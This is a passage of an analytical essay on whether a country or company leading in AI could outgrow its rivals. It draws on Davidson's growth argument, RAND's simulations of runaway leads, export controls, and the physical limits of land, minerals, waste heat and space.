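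It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open models' lag in hacking ability had fallen to four to seven months, from six to ten months through most of 2025. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 signals a new phase in the U.S.-China AI rivalry* suggests that the overall American lead may be growing, because American firms now use AI to develop their next models. Using AI this way would be an early form of the feedback in Davidson's equation.

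These comparisons mostly cover commercially available models, but a leader trying to outgrow its rivals could keep its best models to itself. One case suggests that this would not delay rivals for long. The *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026) reported that Moonshot's model failed to take full control of the target software in all 41 test tasks, while the best American models succeeded in 20 on average. Two months later, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), an American developer reported that the newest model from Zhipu, another Chinese laboratory, could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. However, the comparison covers a single skill, and selected organisations had access to Mythos Preview.

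Some of the catching up comes from the kind of copying Davidson describes. The committee's report, written jointly with the House's select committee on China, cites federal findings that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and replicate their abilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of doing this to Anthropic. A leader could stop this copying by selling less access to its models, but it would lose revenue that pays for its next ones.

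Technology also flows from the follower to the leader. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers to help with about 80,000 guest and host exchanges a day. The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimates that replacing one would take six months. Neither firm has paid the developers anything. If American companies find a Chinese model good enough to build on, so will companies in any third country that the United States refuses to sell to. A blockade would therefore leave most of the world with AI that was a few months old.

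### What a few months are worth

Controls on chips could lengthen the delay, since a laboratory that has copied a method still needs computing power to use it. In November 2026 the United States extended its licensing rules to data centres abroad that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese laboratories had used these centres to run Nvidia chips without importing them. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that export controls and a crackdown on copying could cause a lag of up to nine months. Earlier chip controls also led Chinese firms to concentrate on "good enough" open models, according to the German broadcaster DW, and these models now spread easily.

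How much a nine-month lead matters depends on how fast industry is doubling. If two economies follow the same growth path and one is behind by a fixed delay, the leader is larger by a factor of 2^(delay / doubling time).

| Delay | Output doubles every year | Every three months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 times as large | 2 times | 8 times |
| 9 months | 1.7 times | 8 times | 512 times |
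| 14 months | 2.2 times | 25 times | 16,384 times |

Davidson estimates that industry would initially double once a year. At that rate, a rival 14 months behind, the longest lag in Epoch AI's record, would still have nearly a third of the two countries' combined output. If industry doubled every month, a rival nine months behind would have a fifth of one per cent. With the lags of 2026, a leader could therefore outgrow its rivals only if industry doubled many times faster than Davidson's initial rate.

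A rival's lag in AI models may be a poor guide to its lag in industry. It could download a model in hours but would need years to build a chip plant, so it could have nearly the same AI as the leader and still be several years behind in robots and power stations. This is the main reason to think the table overstates the rival's position. But a rival with a large manufacturing base, such as China, might build robots faster than the leader even with slightly worse AI.

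### If AI does the research

The table also assumes that the delay stays the same while everything else speeds up, which readers of Davidson's essay disputed with him in the comments. One argued that people leak, spy and take products apart at human speed. If AI made a country's research 100 times faster, a rival's engineers would still need about as long as before to work out how a new product functioned, and by then it would be obsolete. Automated research would also leak far less, because few or no people would know the important secrets, a human spy could not join a research team made up of AI systems, and the leader could stop its AI systems from talking much more easily than it could stop a whole industry of people.

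Davidson replied that the followers would have AI too. He argued that if AI made inventing a product 100 times faster, it should speed up copying by at least as much, since the copier starts with more clues. He agreed that spying would become less useful, but thought most technology spreads through what companies sell and publish. The reader answered that AI six months out of date would be hopelessly weak when research was moving that fast. Davidson accepted that this was plausible, but added that progress in AI software must level off eventually, after which the followers would soon have AI about as good as the leader's. If building up industry still took many years from that point, the followers would have time to recover.

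So the disagreement depends on whether the industrial boom would outlast the software boom. The reader expected the two to overlap, with the leader owning more than half of the world's useful industry before anyone else had comparable AI. Evidence from 2026 can't settle this, because people still did much of the research and companies still sold most of the results.

The same reader made the bolder claim that even a small nation could outgrow the rest of the world. He gave the example of Israel, which with a six-month AI lead could earn money from software, drugs and films and spend it on minerals and robot factories. He almost immediately withdrew part of this claim, admitting that the United States would probably catch up quickly if it had more than ten times as much computing power as Israel.

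He added the condition that the rest of the world neither attack the country nor impose a tight blockade. A small country might meet the economic requirements but not this condition, since its factories would occupy a small area and depend on imports. He also predicted that the first group with superintelligence would look for ways to slow its rivals down, perhaps with new weapons or political manipulation. A nuclear rival could try to deter such actions.

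### A precedent for the leader's own allies

Davidson's last objection is that members of a successful bloc could then outgrow each other. If 100 people had equal shares of the economy, then by his argument 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. But then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might prefer a rule that nobody outgrows anybody.

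He replies that the bloc might take the risk, as people who stage coups do. A shared ideology such as democracy might also hold it together, or its members might use AI to bind themselves never to split. If the leader is a single country, its government can stop half of its economy from breaking away. He finds the replies about ideology and government the most convincing.

The reply about government doesn't help an alliance, the kind of leader Davidson thinks most likely to make the effort. The United States produces 25 of the bloc's 50.5 per cent, so the allies would soon have to consider whether it could outgrow them too. Two of them, Britain and France, have nuclear weapons. If AI could make promises binding, that would reassure the allies, but the leader could then make the same kind of promise to its nuclear rivals, and the commitment problem would be much less serious.

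### One company with a short lead

An appendix to the Forethought essay discusses whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the most capable AI. It might get one by automating its own research before anyone else, then using the lead to attract investment and buy most of the world's AI chips. It would then control nearly all of the world's cognitive labour, since AI would by that point do far more thinking than people. But it would own very few factories, and it would have to acquire more physical capital than everyone else combined before a competitor caught up.

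Davidson puts the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion, four times its annual output. No company could buy more than a small fraction of that, so its machines would have to copy themselves. Suppose a company starts with $1 trillion of these machines and has nine months. If they double every month, it ends up with $1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion, compared with about $1.7 trillion if they double once a year.

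The monthly rate need not hold from the start. If the machines improved as they multiplied, so that their growth rate doubled with every three doublings of the stock, the first doubling could take a little over two months. The calculation also assumes that the rest of the world's $400 trillion in capital does not grow. If that capital doubled once during those nine months, the company would need another doubling.

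Davidson at first thought it unlikely that machines could double in number every month so soon after AGI. He later decided that he should have considered how fast they could multiply at a later point, after AI had finished rapidly improving its own software. By then the company would have much better AI and would have had longer to experiment with robots. After building a rough model of this, he still thought the company probably wouldn't succeed, but he rated its chances higher than before.

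A company can more easily refuse sales that would help others catch up than a country can, because it has a single management, whereas a government has to restrain thousands of firms that want to sell. The company's main obstacle would be its own government, which would have strong security reasons to step in before a private firm owned most of the world's industry. A foreign nuclear power would have the same reasons but no legal authority over the company. It would have less than a year to decide what to do, and it could not be sure whether the company's government was failing to control the firm or quietly backing it.

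## Simulations of a permanent economic lead

In Davidson's model, a lead widens because larger economies grow faster, and he considers diffusion afterwards, as an objection. Tobias Sytsma, an economist at RAND, put both forces into one set of equations and ran them thousands of times with different strengths. He was looking for a *decisive economic advantage*, his term for a lead that keeps widening through the ordinary working of the economy until nothing the follower can feasibly do would restore the balance. The term describes a capacity to dominate, and Sytsma leaves open whether the leader would use it and whether deterrence would stop it.

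### Two blocs and four gaps

The model has a leader and a follower, each a country or group of countries, and tracks four gaps between them. *Technology* is the quality of each side's AI and production methods. *Deployment* is how much work each side's AI does. *Hardware* is the chips, data centres and electricity each side has for running AI, and *capital* is all its other machines and buildings. Together these four gaps determine the gap in income per head.

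Sytsma measures the gaps in logarithms, so a gap of 0 means the two sides are level, 0.7 means the leader is twice as well off, and 4.6 means a hundred times. With x for the technology gap, z for deployment and k for capital, the income gap is:

y = 0.3k + 0.7(x + z)

In half of the runs, investment responds to productivity at once, so k and the income gap both equal x + z. In the other half, capital builds up slowly out of savings, so the follower has some time before the full gap appears. If hardware is scarce, the simulations include only as much deployment as it can support.

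The technology gap changes according to this equation:

dx/dt = φ + λ·x + β·z

φ is the leader's head start, which lasts for some months and then fades. β is how much the leader learns from using AI more widely. The most important term is λ, which determines what a technology lead does when left alone. If λ is negative, the follower copies faster than the leader pulls away, and at −0.14 half of the gap closes in five years. If λ is positive, better AI helps to build still better AI, and the gap widens by itself. At +0.14 it doubles every five years. Doubling a logarithm means squaring the ratio behind it, so a leader whose technology was twice as good as its rival's would be 4 times as good after five years, 16 times after ten and 256 times after fifteen.

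### How a lead could feed itself

RAND calls a positive λ an intelligence explosion. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) attributes the same idea to people who expect one actor to dominate through AI. In their view, once AI does the research, any gap can only grow, so even a small lead becomes insurmountable.

A lead can also widen when λ is negative. Wide use of AI produces data and experience that improve it, and better AI is put to more uses. Sytsma calls this the development flywheel. If ρ is how strongly better technology increases deployment, the two leads keep growing when β × ρ exceeds the product of the rates at which they would otherwise fade. For leads that fade at 20 per cent a year, that product is 0.04, so β and ρ need only be a little over 0.2 each. Sytsma let both range from 0 to 1, which makes the condition easy to meet. Yet only two of his runs produced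 a hundredfold income gap this way, because fast deployment soon ran short of chips and power.

At that point the leader's extra income starts to matter, because the leader can spend it on hardware, run more AI, learn more from it and earn still more. The follower might copy every idea and still lack the machines to use them. Sytsma tested reinvestment values corresponding to 0.3 to 10 per cent of output a year. The low figure is close to world spending on cloud computing in 2025, and the high one would be on the scale of a wartime mobilisation.

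### What happened in 4,000 runs

Each run covers 20 years. The leader gets a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, during which it gains in technology, deployment and hardware at rates drawn at random. The largest possible head start leaves it about seven times ahead in each of the three. The model's equations determine the rest of the run.

About a fifth of the runs converge, meaning that the lead dies away, and this share hardly depends on the length of the head start. The share that reach a hundredfold income gap does depend on it:

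| Head start | Fast investment | Slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

In the remaining runs the gap is widening but has not reached a hundredfold by year 20. It is usually still small, with the leader on average only 30 per cent richer. So the two sides usually end up either roughly level or vastly unequal, and the model rarely produces a leader that stays at, say, ten times richer.

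Self-reinforcing AI progress occurs in 96 per cent of the runs that reach a hundredfold gap. They take about ten years on average, and RAND puts the fastest at about three. Runs in which the gap grows through deployment and hardware alone typically take 14.5 years.

If two countries start level, the leader's economy must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than its rival's to be 100 times as large after 20 years. Even the extreme scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) has American growth reaching only 15 per cent a year by 2030. A country that grew at that rate for 20 years, while its rival did not grow at all, would end up with an economy about 16 times as large. An earlier RAND report, *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), found growth advantages of about the required size, 25 points or more by 2045, but only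 where AI agents make up at least 90 per cent of the research workforce.

The simulations measure income per head, but outgrowing a rival depends on total output. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so a hundredfold gap in income per head would make the American economy about 25 times as large as China's, leaving China with nearly 4 per cent of the two countries' combined output. Russia has fewer than half as many people as the United States, so its share in the same comparison would be less than half of one per cent. If two blocs had equal populations and the same hundredfold gap, a leader that spent a tenth of its annual income on hardware would spend ten times its rival's entire annual output.

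### How much depends on λ

The shares in the table depend heavily on how Sytsma chose λ, so they don't show that an AI leader has about an even chance of becoming a hundred times richer than its rivals.

He drew it evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so more than 60 per cent of the draws are positive, and positive values build in self-reinforcing progress from the start. Within the ranges he used for everything else, all of those runs diverge.

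Since 62.5 per cent of draws were positive, about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had self-reinforcing progress. A hundredfold gap appeared in 1,942 of those runs, or 78 per cent, and in 82 of the remaining 1,500 or so, or about 5 per cent. These rates imply a hundredfold gap in about 13 per cent of cases if self-reinforcing progress has a one-in-ten chance, and in about 42 per cent if it has an even chance.

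The top of the range is also a guess. It starts from an estimate by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson that automating AI research would make software progress three to six times as fast. Sytsma uses a fourfold increase and assumes that only the leader has such automation, that half of software progress matters to the wider economy, and that a quarter of the leader's speed-up remains after copying. That gives 0.53, which he rounds down to 0.5. But this number is the rate at which the leader would pull away, and the equation multiplies it by the size of the existing gap. That multiplication leaves the rate unchanged only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Beyond that, the equation makes the leader accelerate in a way that the estimate doesn't support.

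The model also has no ceiling. Sytsma notes that if followers copied faster the further behind they fell, fewer leads would run away, and those that did would settle at a very large but finite gap. He assumes that AI can do all human work and reliably does what its operators want. A lead could still run away if AI could not do all human work, though the timing would probably change.

It is not yet clear whether λ is positive. In September, Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that Chinese laboratories were catching up despite having less computing power, because they used it more efficiently. In December, 祁 (2026), a Chinese AI entrepreneur, wrote in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?") that the gap was widening. The best American model scored 65 on an index published by the firm Artificial Analysis, and the best Chinese model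 scored 47. 祁 suspects that AI has begun to improve AI. But the firm had made its tests harder in late October, and the same Chinese model had ranked fourth in the world on the older version, so some of the new gap comes from the change in tests.

Even if the lag stays at the seven months that Epoch AI measured, the gap in quality will grow if AI progress speeds up.

The hardware gap is easier to see. Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, an essay by Dan Wang, puts American computing capacity at roughly seven times China's. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine times and considers this a more important advantage than a few months of research, because better AI turns computing power into more researchers and workers. Either figure is about as large as the biggest head start in RAND's runs. A lead that large favours the slower and rarer route to dominance,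 through reinvestment, which doesn't need a positive λ and occurred in 80 of 4,000 runs.

### Resisting at a fivefold gap

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do about falling behind. He took the runs that had ended in a hundredfold gap, restarted them from the moment the leader first became five times richer, and let the follower respond.

One response, which he calls full-stack denial, combines tight controls on advanced chips with restrictions on the supplies and infrastructure that the leader needs to expand. The other, ecosystem containment, tries to keep the leader's AI out of third countries through technical standards, procurement rules and limits on platform access. The table gives the share of runs in which each prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20.

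| Response | With self-reinforcing progress | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

Where progress was self-reinforcing and strong denial failed, it delayed the hundredfold gap by only 1.3 years on average.

The 12 per cent figure depends heavily on how Sytsma defined "strong" denial. His strongest denial lowers λ by 0.06, so it can stop self-reinforcing progress only where λ started below 0.06, about an eighth of the positive range. A follower that could do more damage, for example by sabotage, might do better. But the leader in these runs never retaliates or looks for other suppliers, so a real follower might do worse.

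RAND concludes that a weaker response made early works better than a stronger one made late, because the gap is smaller and the feedback slower early on. The simulations partly support this when progress is self-reinforcing. Strong denial works about 25 per cent of the time if it starts early, roughly twice as often as when it starts at a fivefold gap, but it still usually fails. Without self-reinforcing progress, timing matters less than RAND's conclusion suggests. Strong denial works about equally well across a range of early starting points, and when started at a fivefold gap it prevents three times as many hundredfold gaps as weak denial does.

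### When a nuclear rival would have to act

A nuclear rival that believed these results would have to decide whether to resist while the gap is small, when resistance works best but the rival has least reason to think it is in danger. Sytsma compared several scenarios that began with the same six-month head start, including one where AI progress soon stalls and one where it explodes. All of them followed the same path while the head start lasted, so the rival couldn't tell during that time which one it was in. Income statistics wouldn't help it much either, because Americans already earn about six times as much per person as Chinese people at market exchange rates, for reasons that have little to do with AI.

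The test of late resistance also leaves out false alarms, because it includes only runs that end in a hundredfold gap. A real government would have to decide without knowing how large the gap would become. In about half of all runs, the leader never comes close to a hundredfold gap. A rival that provoked a crisis in the first year of one of those runs would have risked nuclear war over a lead that was going to fade or stay small.

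Doubt about whether an economic lead will last should make an early nuclear threat less attractive. In the earlier brinkmanship example, the rival could justify up to about an 18 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the rival thinks only half of such leads will last, the expected gain is halved and the limit falls to about 10 per cent, which is still alarmingly high.

The model leaves out war, alliances and most political responses, so it can't show whether a rival would take that risk. It may also overstate how much a nuclear rival loses by waiting. Trade restrictions become less effective as the leader grows richer and can more easily replace what its rivals withhold, but a nuclear arsenal doesn't become less effective for that reason. A rival confident of keeping its second-strike capability could therefore wait for better evidence.

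Rivals also differ in what they could try before making nuclear threats. Full-stack denial requires control over something the leader needs. China could attempt a version of it because it makes many of the materials and components used in American technology. Russia has much less to withhold, and North Korea has almost nothing. Their economic resistance would be weak even if they started early, and nuclear weapons are their only strong means of pressure.

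## Explosive growth confined to Earth

Neither Davidson's equation nor Sytsma's simulations include land, minerals or weather. A real economy depends on all three, and a leader that kept growing would eventually need more than its own territory could supply. So on Earth, a country can outgrow its rivals without taking anything from them, but only up to a certain size, which simple arithmetic can roughly estimate.

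### How far one country's land would go

Energy use is a crude measure of how much physical industry a country can run. The EIA, the American government's energy statistics agency, reports in *The 250-year history of U.S. energy consumption* (2026) that the United States used 96 quadrillion British thermal units in 2025, an average of about 3.2 terawatts (trillion watts). The world used just over 600 exajoules, or about 19 terawatts, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026).

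Averaged over nights, clouds and seasons, very roughly 200 watts of sunlight fall on each square metre of American land. Suppose solar panels that turn 20 per cent of it into electricity covered all 9.15 million square kilometres. They would produce

200 × 0.20 × 9.15 trillion square metres ≈ 370 terawatts

or about 115 times what the country uses now. That is almost seven doublings, so if industry doubled every year, the leader would run out of land in about seven years.

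Real solar farms leave gaps between the rows, so panels typically cover 25 to 50 per cent of the ground (Bolinger and Bolinger 2022, *Land Requirements for Utility-Scale PV*). That would cut the total to between 90 and 185 terawatts. But a terawatt of electricity from panels could replace up to three terawatts of coal or oil, because two-thirds of the world's energy supply is wasted as heat, according to the Energy Institute's review. The two corrections roughly cancel. Even if they didn't, an error of a factor of two would change the date by only one doubling time.

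The starting point matters more, because the seven doublings begin from all American energy use, 82 per cent of which is fossil fuel. DieselNet's *Energy Institute releases 2026 Statistical Review of World Energy* reports that the world's solar panels supplied 10.12 exajoules in 2025, an average of about a third of a terawatt. Reaching 370 terawatts from there takes about ten doublings, which would take 27 years at solar power's 2025 growth rate of 30 per cent.

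No country would cover all its farms and cities with solar panels, but the leader could go through most of its doublings without coming close to that. Three doublings before full coverage, panels would cover only an eighth of the country.

The table assumes that the United States leads in AI and starts with 25 per cent of world output, that its output grows at the same rate as its energy use, and that output in the rest of the world stays constant. The last column gives the heat the United States would add to the planet, averaged over the Earth's surface, if all its energy came from fuel.

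| Doublings | Energy use | Share of world output | Added heat per square metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 terawatts | 25% | 0.006 watts |
| 5 | 100 terawatts | 91% | 0.2 watts |
| 7 | 410 terawatts | 98% | 0.8 watts |
| 9 | 1,600 terawatts | 99.4% | 3.2 watts |
| 12 | 13,000 terawatts | 99.9% | 26 watts |

The leader could reach 98 per cent of world output at about the time its own land was full. That supports peaceful outgrowing, but only if the other countries stand still. If they follow a few years later, a land limit helps them, because the leader's growth slows once its territory is full while they go on filling theirs. The World Bank's *Solar Photovoltaic Power Potential by Country* (2020) found that the solar potential of most countries far exceeds their electricity demand. The United States has about 6 per cent of the world's land. Russia has about 11 per cent, though much of it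 gets little sun.

Davidson makes a similar point about technology in his Forethought essay. A leader that reaches the limits of what technology can do will stop growing, and its rivals will catch up unless it has taken new resources by then. A leader could therefore become dominant for a while without expanding beyond its borders, but it would have a strong reason to expand if it wanted to remain dominant.

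### Minerals and components from abroad

The leader would run short of foreign minerals long before it ran short of land. In 2025 the United States relied on imports for all of its consumption of 16 minerals and more than half of its consumption of 54, according to the National Mining Association, an American industry group.

China, a nuclear rival, has the most control over some of these supplies. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA), in 2024 it mined 60 per cent of the rare earths used in magnets, refined 91 per cent and made 94 per cent of the strongest permanent magnets, which are used in motors, robots and missiles. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. The IEA reports that some carmakers had to cut or stop production.

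That October, China announced much wider controls, which would also have covered foreign products containing Chinese rare earths. It suspended them after a summit with the United States, and in November 2026 it extended the pause by only two months, to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April licensing rules remain in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). China has also paused its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January, but it still forbids sales of such goods to the American military, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). China produces 99 per cent of the world's newly extracted raw gallium, based on figures in the US Geological Survey's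 *Mineral Commodity Summaries* (2026).

A rich leader could buy its way out of most of this. The IEA estimates that a supply chain for magnet rare earths outside China would require about $60 billion in investment over ten years. Full Chinese controls would put $6.5 trillion of production a year at risk. Higher prices would also do little harm, since even a tripling of rare-earth prices would add only 0.1 per cent to the cost of a car, according to the IEA's review of critical minerals.

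Delays are harder to solve with money, since some of the specialised equipment takes several years to obtain outside China. A leader whose industry could double every year would lose a doubling for each year it waited, though it might use AI to design its own equipment.

It could also substitute other materials. Japan cut its demand for rare earths by 30 per cent after Chinese export controls in 2010, and some electric motors use no rare-earth magnets at all. Rare earths have substitutes for many uses, but these are generally less effective (USGS, 2026).

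Recycling would help much less, because an economy that doubles every year has very little scrap compared with what it is building. If machines last five years, those wearing out now were built when production was a thirty-second of its present level, so even perfect recycling would supply only about 3 per cent of the metal for new machines.

Mines would have to supply the rest. The world mined 390,000 tonnes of rare earths in 2025 and has known reserves of more than 85 million tonnes. At today's rate the reserves would last over 200 years, but if mining doubled every year, 85 million tonnes would be gone within eight years. But reserves include only what is worth mining now, and rare earths are fairly common in the Earth's crust. A leader with abundant energy and robot labour could mine much poorer ore, some of it at home.

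The leader's demand for minerals gives China income and a non-nuclear means of pressure. Poorer rivals could suffer more. The IEA already expects copper supply in 2035 to fall 25 per cent short of demand, and a leader a hundred times richer than Pakistan could easily outbid it. At first that would be a nuisance, but Pakistanis could lose their livelihoods if the country could no longer afford to maintain its power grid. Nuclear states have treated economic strangulation as a possible reason for war. However, the leader would be attacking someone only if it seized a mine or blockaded a supplier rather than wait to buy what it needed.

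### The high seas and the seabed

Davidson lists the high seas, the waters beyond any state's jurisdiction, as an unclaimed resource. They cover more than 200 million square kilometres, over 20 times the land area of the United States. Under the same assumptions as before, floating panels there could supply more than 8,000 terawatts, enough for another four or five doublings.

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets any state build installations on the high seas, provided it has due regard for others' interests, but forbids any state from claiming the water as its own. A few floating factories would comply with those rules. But a leader that covered a large part of the Pacific with them would exclude everyone else in practice, even if it claimed no sovereignty. Fishing fleets would lose their grounds, and the shade would kill much of the plankton that fish depend on, so countries that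 live partly on fish would lose part of their livelihood.

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea calls minerals on the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind and puts an international authority in charge of mining them. The United States has never joined, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law, including in international waters. China objected. Seabed ore contains nickel, cobalt, manganese and copper, so it could free a country leading in AI from some foreign suppliers. Mining it without the authority's approval would break a rule that most states accept, but it would not threaten any nuclear rival's survival.

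Submarines are a much more serious matter, because a rival's second-strike capability may depend on a handful of them staying hidden. Thousands of floating factories, with cables, cameras and underwater robots to maintain them, could also track submarines very well. Even if the leader had no such purpose, the rival would have trouble verifying that, and it couldn't say which waters the leader should avoid without revealing where its submarines patrol. Building at sea looks more like preparation for a disarming strike than any other way to expand on Earth without crossing a border.

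The leader can't dispel that suspicion through purchases or recycling, but it could avoid industrialising the open ocean by keeping its industry on land or putting it in the coastal waters that the law already reserves for it.

### What growth would do to the atmosphere

Carbon dioxide emitted in one country spreads through the whole atmosphere. If the leader produced 370 terawatts with the world's present mix of fuels, which is 86 per cent fossil, it would emit about 700 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, based on the Energy Institute's totals. The world's energy sector now takes nearly twenty years to emit that much. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) lists coal, oil and gas resources that would last more than fifty years at that rate of use, so a shortage of fuel would not prevent these emissions.

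Much of the harm would come from people losing their livelihoods to failed harvests, flooded coasts and dangerous heat. This harm would be hard to call an attack, partly because the rivals burn coal too and partly because nobody can trace a particular drought to one country's emissions.

The leader could avoid most of this harm by using solar panels or nuclear power. Renewables, mainly solar, were already the largest source of growth in the world's energy supply in 2025. But the leader might still burn fossil fuels if that were the quickest way to grow. American coal use rose by 10 per cent in 2025 because gas had become expensive, and the United States produced more than a third of the worldwide increase in energy emissions.

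The leading country might also try to cool the planet, for example by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. This would be cheap for a very large economy and might work, but it could also shift rainfall in other countries. A rival whose monsoon failed could then blame a deliberate act, even if the monsoon would have failed anyway.

### Waste heat

Even with clean energy, heat sets a final limit on growth on Earth. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose more heat only by becoming warmer and radiating more into space. Reusing the heat, for instance to warm buildings, doesn't get rid of it.

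The Earth's surface covers 510 million square kilometres, so 510 terawatts of added heat would average 1 watt per square metre. The world's current energy use of 19 terawatts comes to less than 0.04 watts per square metre, even if all of it counts as added heat. The net warming effect of human activity to date, mostly from greenhouse gases, is about 3 watts per square metre. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) calls the present contribution of waste heat negligible beside that of carbon emissions. But the waste heat of an American leader that ran on fuel would match today's total human warming effect after about nine doublings of its energy use.

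How much our energy use heats the planet depends largely on the source. Fusion, fission and fossil fuels release energy that was stored in matter, so all of it is new heat. Solar panels mostly capture sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, and the electricity they produce turns into heat somewhere else. They add heat to the planet only because they are usually darker than the ground they cover.

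Suppose 200 watts of sunlight fall on a square metre of ground that reflects 20 per cent of it. The ground absorbs 160 watts. A solar panel that reflects only 10 per cent absorbs 180 watts, so it adds 20 watts of heat to the planet while giving the leader 40 watts of electricity. A nuclear plant that turns a third of its heat into electricity would release 120 watts of heat to supply the same 40 watts. On these assumptions, 370 terawatts of solar electricity would add about 0.4 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, and the same amount of nuclear electricity would add about 2.2.

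Panels would add more heat over pale desert and almost none over the sea, which is already dark. The advantage disappears if the panels are in orbit, because solar energy collected in space and beamed to the ground adds extra heat (*Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society*, 2014).

*Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications* (2018) estimates that about 12,000 terawatts of added heat would warm the Earth by 7 degrees, and 22,000 by 12 degrees. The leader in the table would pass the first figure at its twelfth doubling. The calculation assumes that the planet's reflectivity and ability to radiate heat stay constant. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, so the true warming would probably be greater.

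Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that if energy use grows by 15 per cent a year, the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in 67 years. That date deserves some scepticism, because they take the growth rate from data centres, which used only 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, and apply it to all energy. One of them also works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that would benefit if industry moved to space. But their limit is only about 14 doublings away from present world energy use, so if energy use doubled every year, it would arrive in about 14 years.

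Heat is less dangerous politically than carbon dioxide for two reasons. It would fall most heavily on the leader, at least at first. If the United States were the leader and released 370 terawatts on its own territory, Americans would face 40 extra watts per square metre, more than fifty times the world average. The heating would also stop when the machines stopped, whereas carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. A rival could therefore limit itself to protesting and waiting.

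On the other hand, the leader's waste heat would deprive rivals of something they could not replace. Suppose governments agreed that the world's industry should add no more than 1 watt of heat per square metre. That would allow 510 terawatts in total, and the leader would be using 410 of them at its seventh doubling. A rival that built up its industry ten years later could complain, with some justice, that the leader had used up most of the allowance and left it little room to grow.

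A heat limit would also give the rival a focal point, which growth in general lacks. Governments already treat 1.5 degrees of warming as a limit, and satellites can measure how much heat a country gives off. A threat of nuclear war to prevent 1 watt per square metre of heating would still be hard to believe, because the war would do the rival far more damage than the warming. At 26 watts, a hot country such as Pakistan might expect the warming to do it about as much damage as the war.

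### Plenty of room, very little time

Some people expect Earth alone to have room for many orders of magnitude of growth, enough for a leader to become dominant without going into space. Others think shared limits would stop growth within years. Both views fit the figures. An increase in power from 3.2 to 13,000 terawatts is more than three and a half orders of magnitude, and it would take about 420 years at 2 per cent growth a year but only 12 years if power doubled annually.

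Output can grow faster than energy use. *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (2020) concludes that at 2 per cent growth, heat will cap the size of the world economy within a few centuries unless output can be largely separated from energy. Over the last 75 years the world economy grew 14-fold while energy demand grew sixfold, so output per unit of energy only a little more than doubled. Another gain of that size would let the economy double about once more without using more energy. An economy made up largely of computing might do much better, because the efficiency of chips has improved far faster than that of steelworks or lorries. Such an economy could keep growing long after its energy use had levelled off.

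Earth seems to have enough room for a leader to outgrow its rivals, but whether it could do so peacefully depends more on time. The leader in the table goes from 0.2 to 3.2 watts of added heat in four doublings. States would have about four years to divide up the right to heat the planet, while one of them was outgrowing all the others. By comparison, they spent nine years negotiating the Law of the Sea convention and another twelve bringing it into force.

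A leader can avoid most of the conflicts along the way by paying more for minerals or waiting for new mines, leaving coal in the ground, and keeping its factories out of waters where submarines hide. Each of these steps would slow its growth, so a government that feared losing its lead might not take them. But none would prevent it from reaching several times the output of the rest of the world combined.

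If the leader keeps increasing its energy use on Earth, it can't avoid encroaching on other countries from around the seventh doubling, because it must then either collect sunlight outside its borders or add heat to everyone's climate. It could stop there, with an economy some 40 times the size of everyone else's combined, but its rivals would then have time to catch up. To prevent that, it would have to intrude on what it shares with them or move its industry off the planet.

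## Claiming the resources of space

Davidson's second argument in the Forethought essay is that a leader could gain control of far more energy by moving its industry off the planet. The Sun gives off about 2.2 billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. A country that controlled all of Earth but nothing beyond it would have less than a billionth of the total, so whoever controlled most of the rest would control nearly all the energy.

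Solar panels covering all American land could supply about 370 terawatts. Panels of the same efficiency surrounding the Sun could supply about 200 billion times as much, enough for another 37 doublings if, as Davidson notes, raw materials don't run out first.

### Two ways to end up with nearly everything

Suppose the leading country produces 60 per cent of world output when large-scale industry in space becomes possible. If arriving first lets it take more than 90 per cent of the solar system's resources, it will become dominant. If every country instead takes a share proportional to its economic output, the leader's share will stay at 60 per cent.

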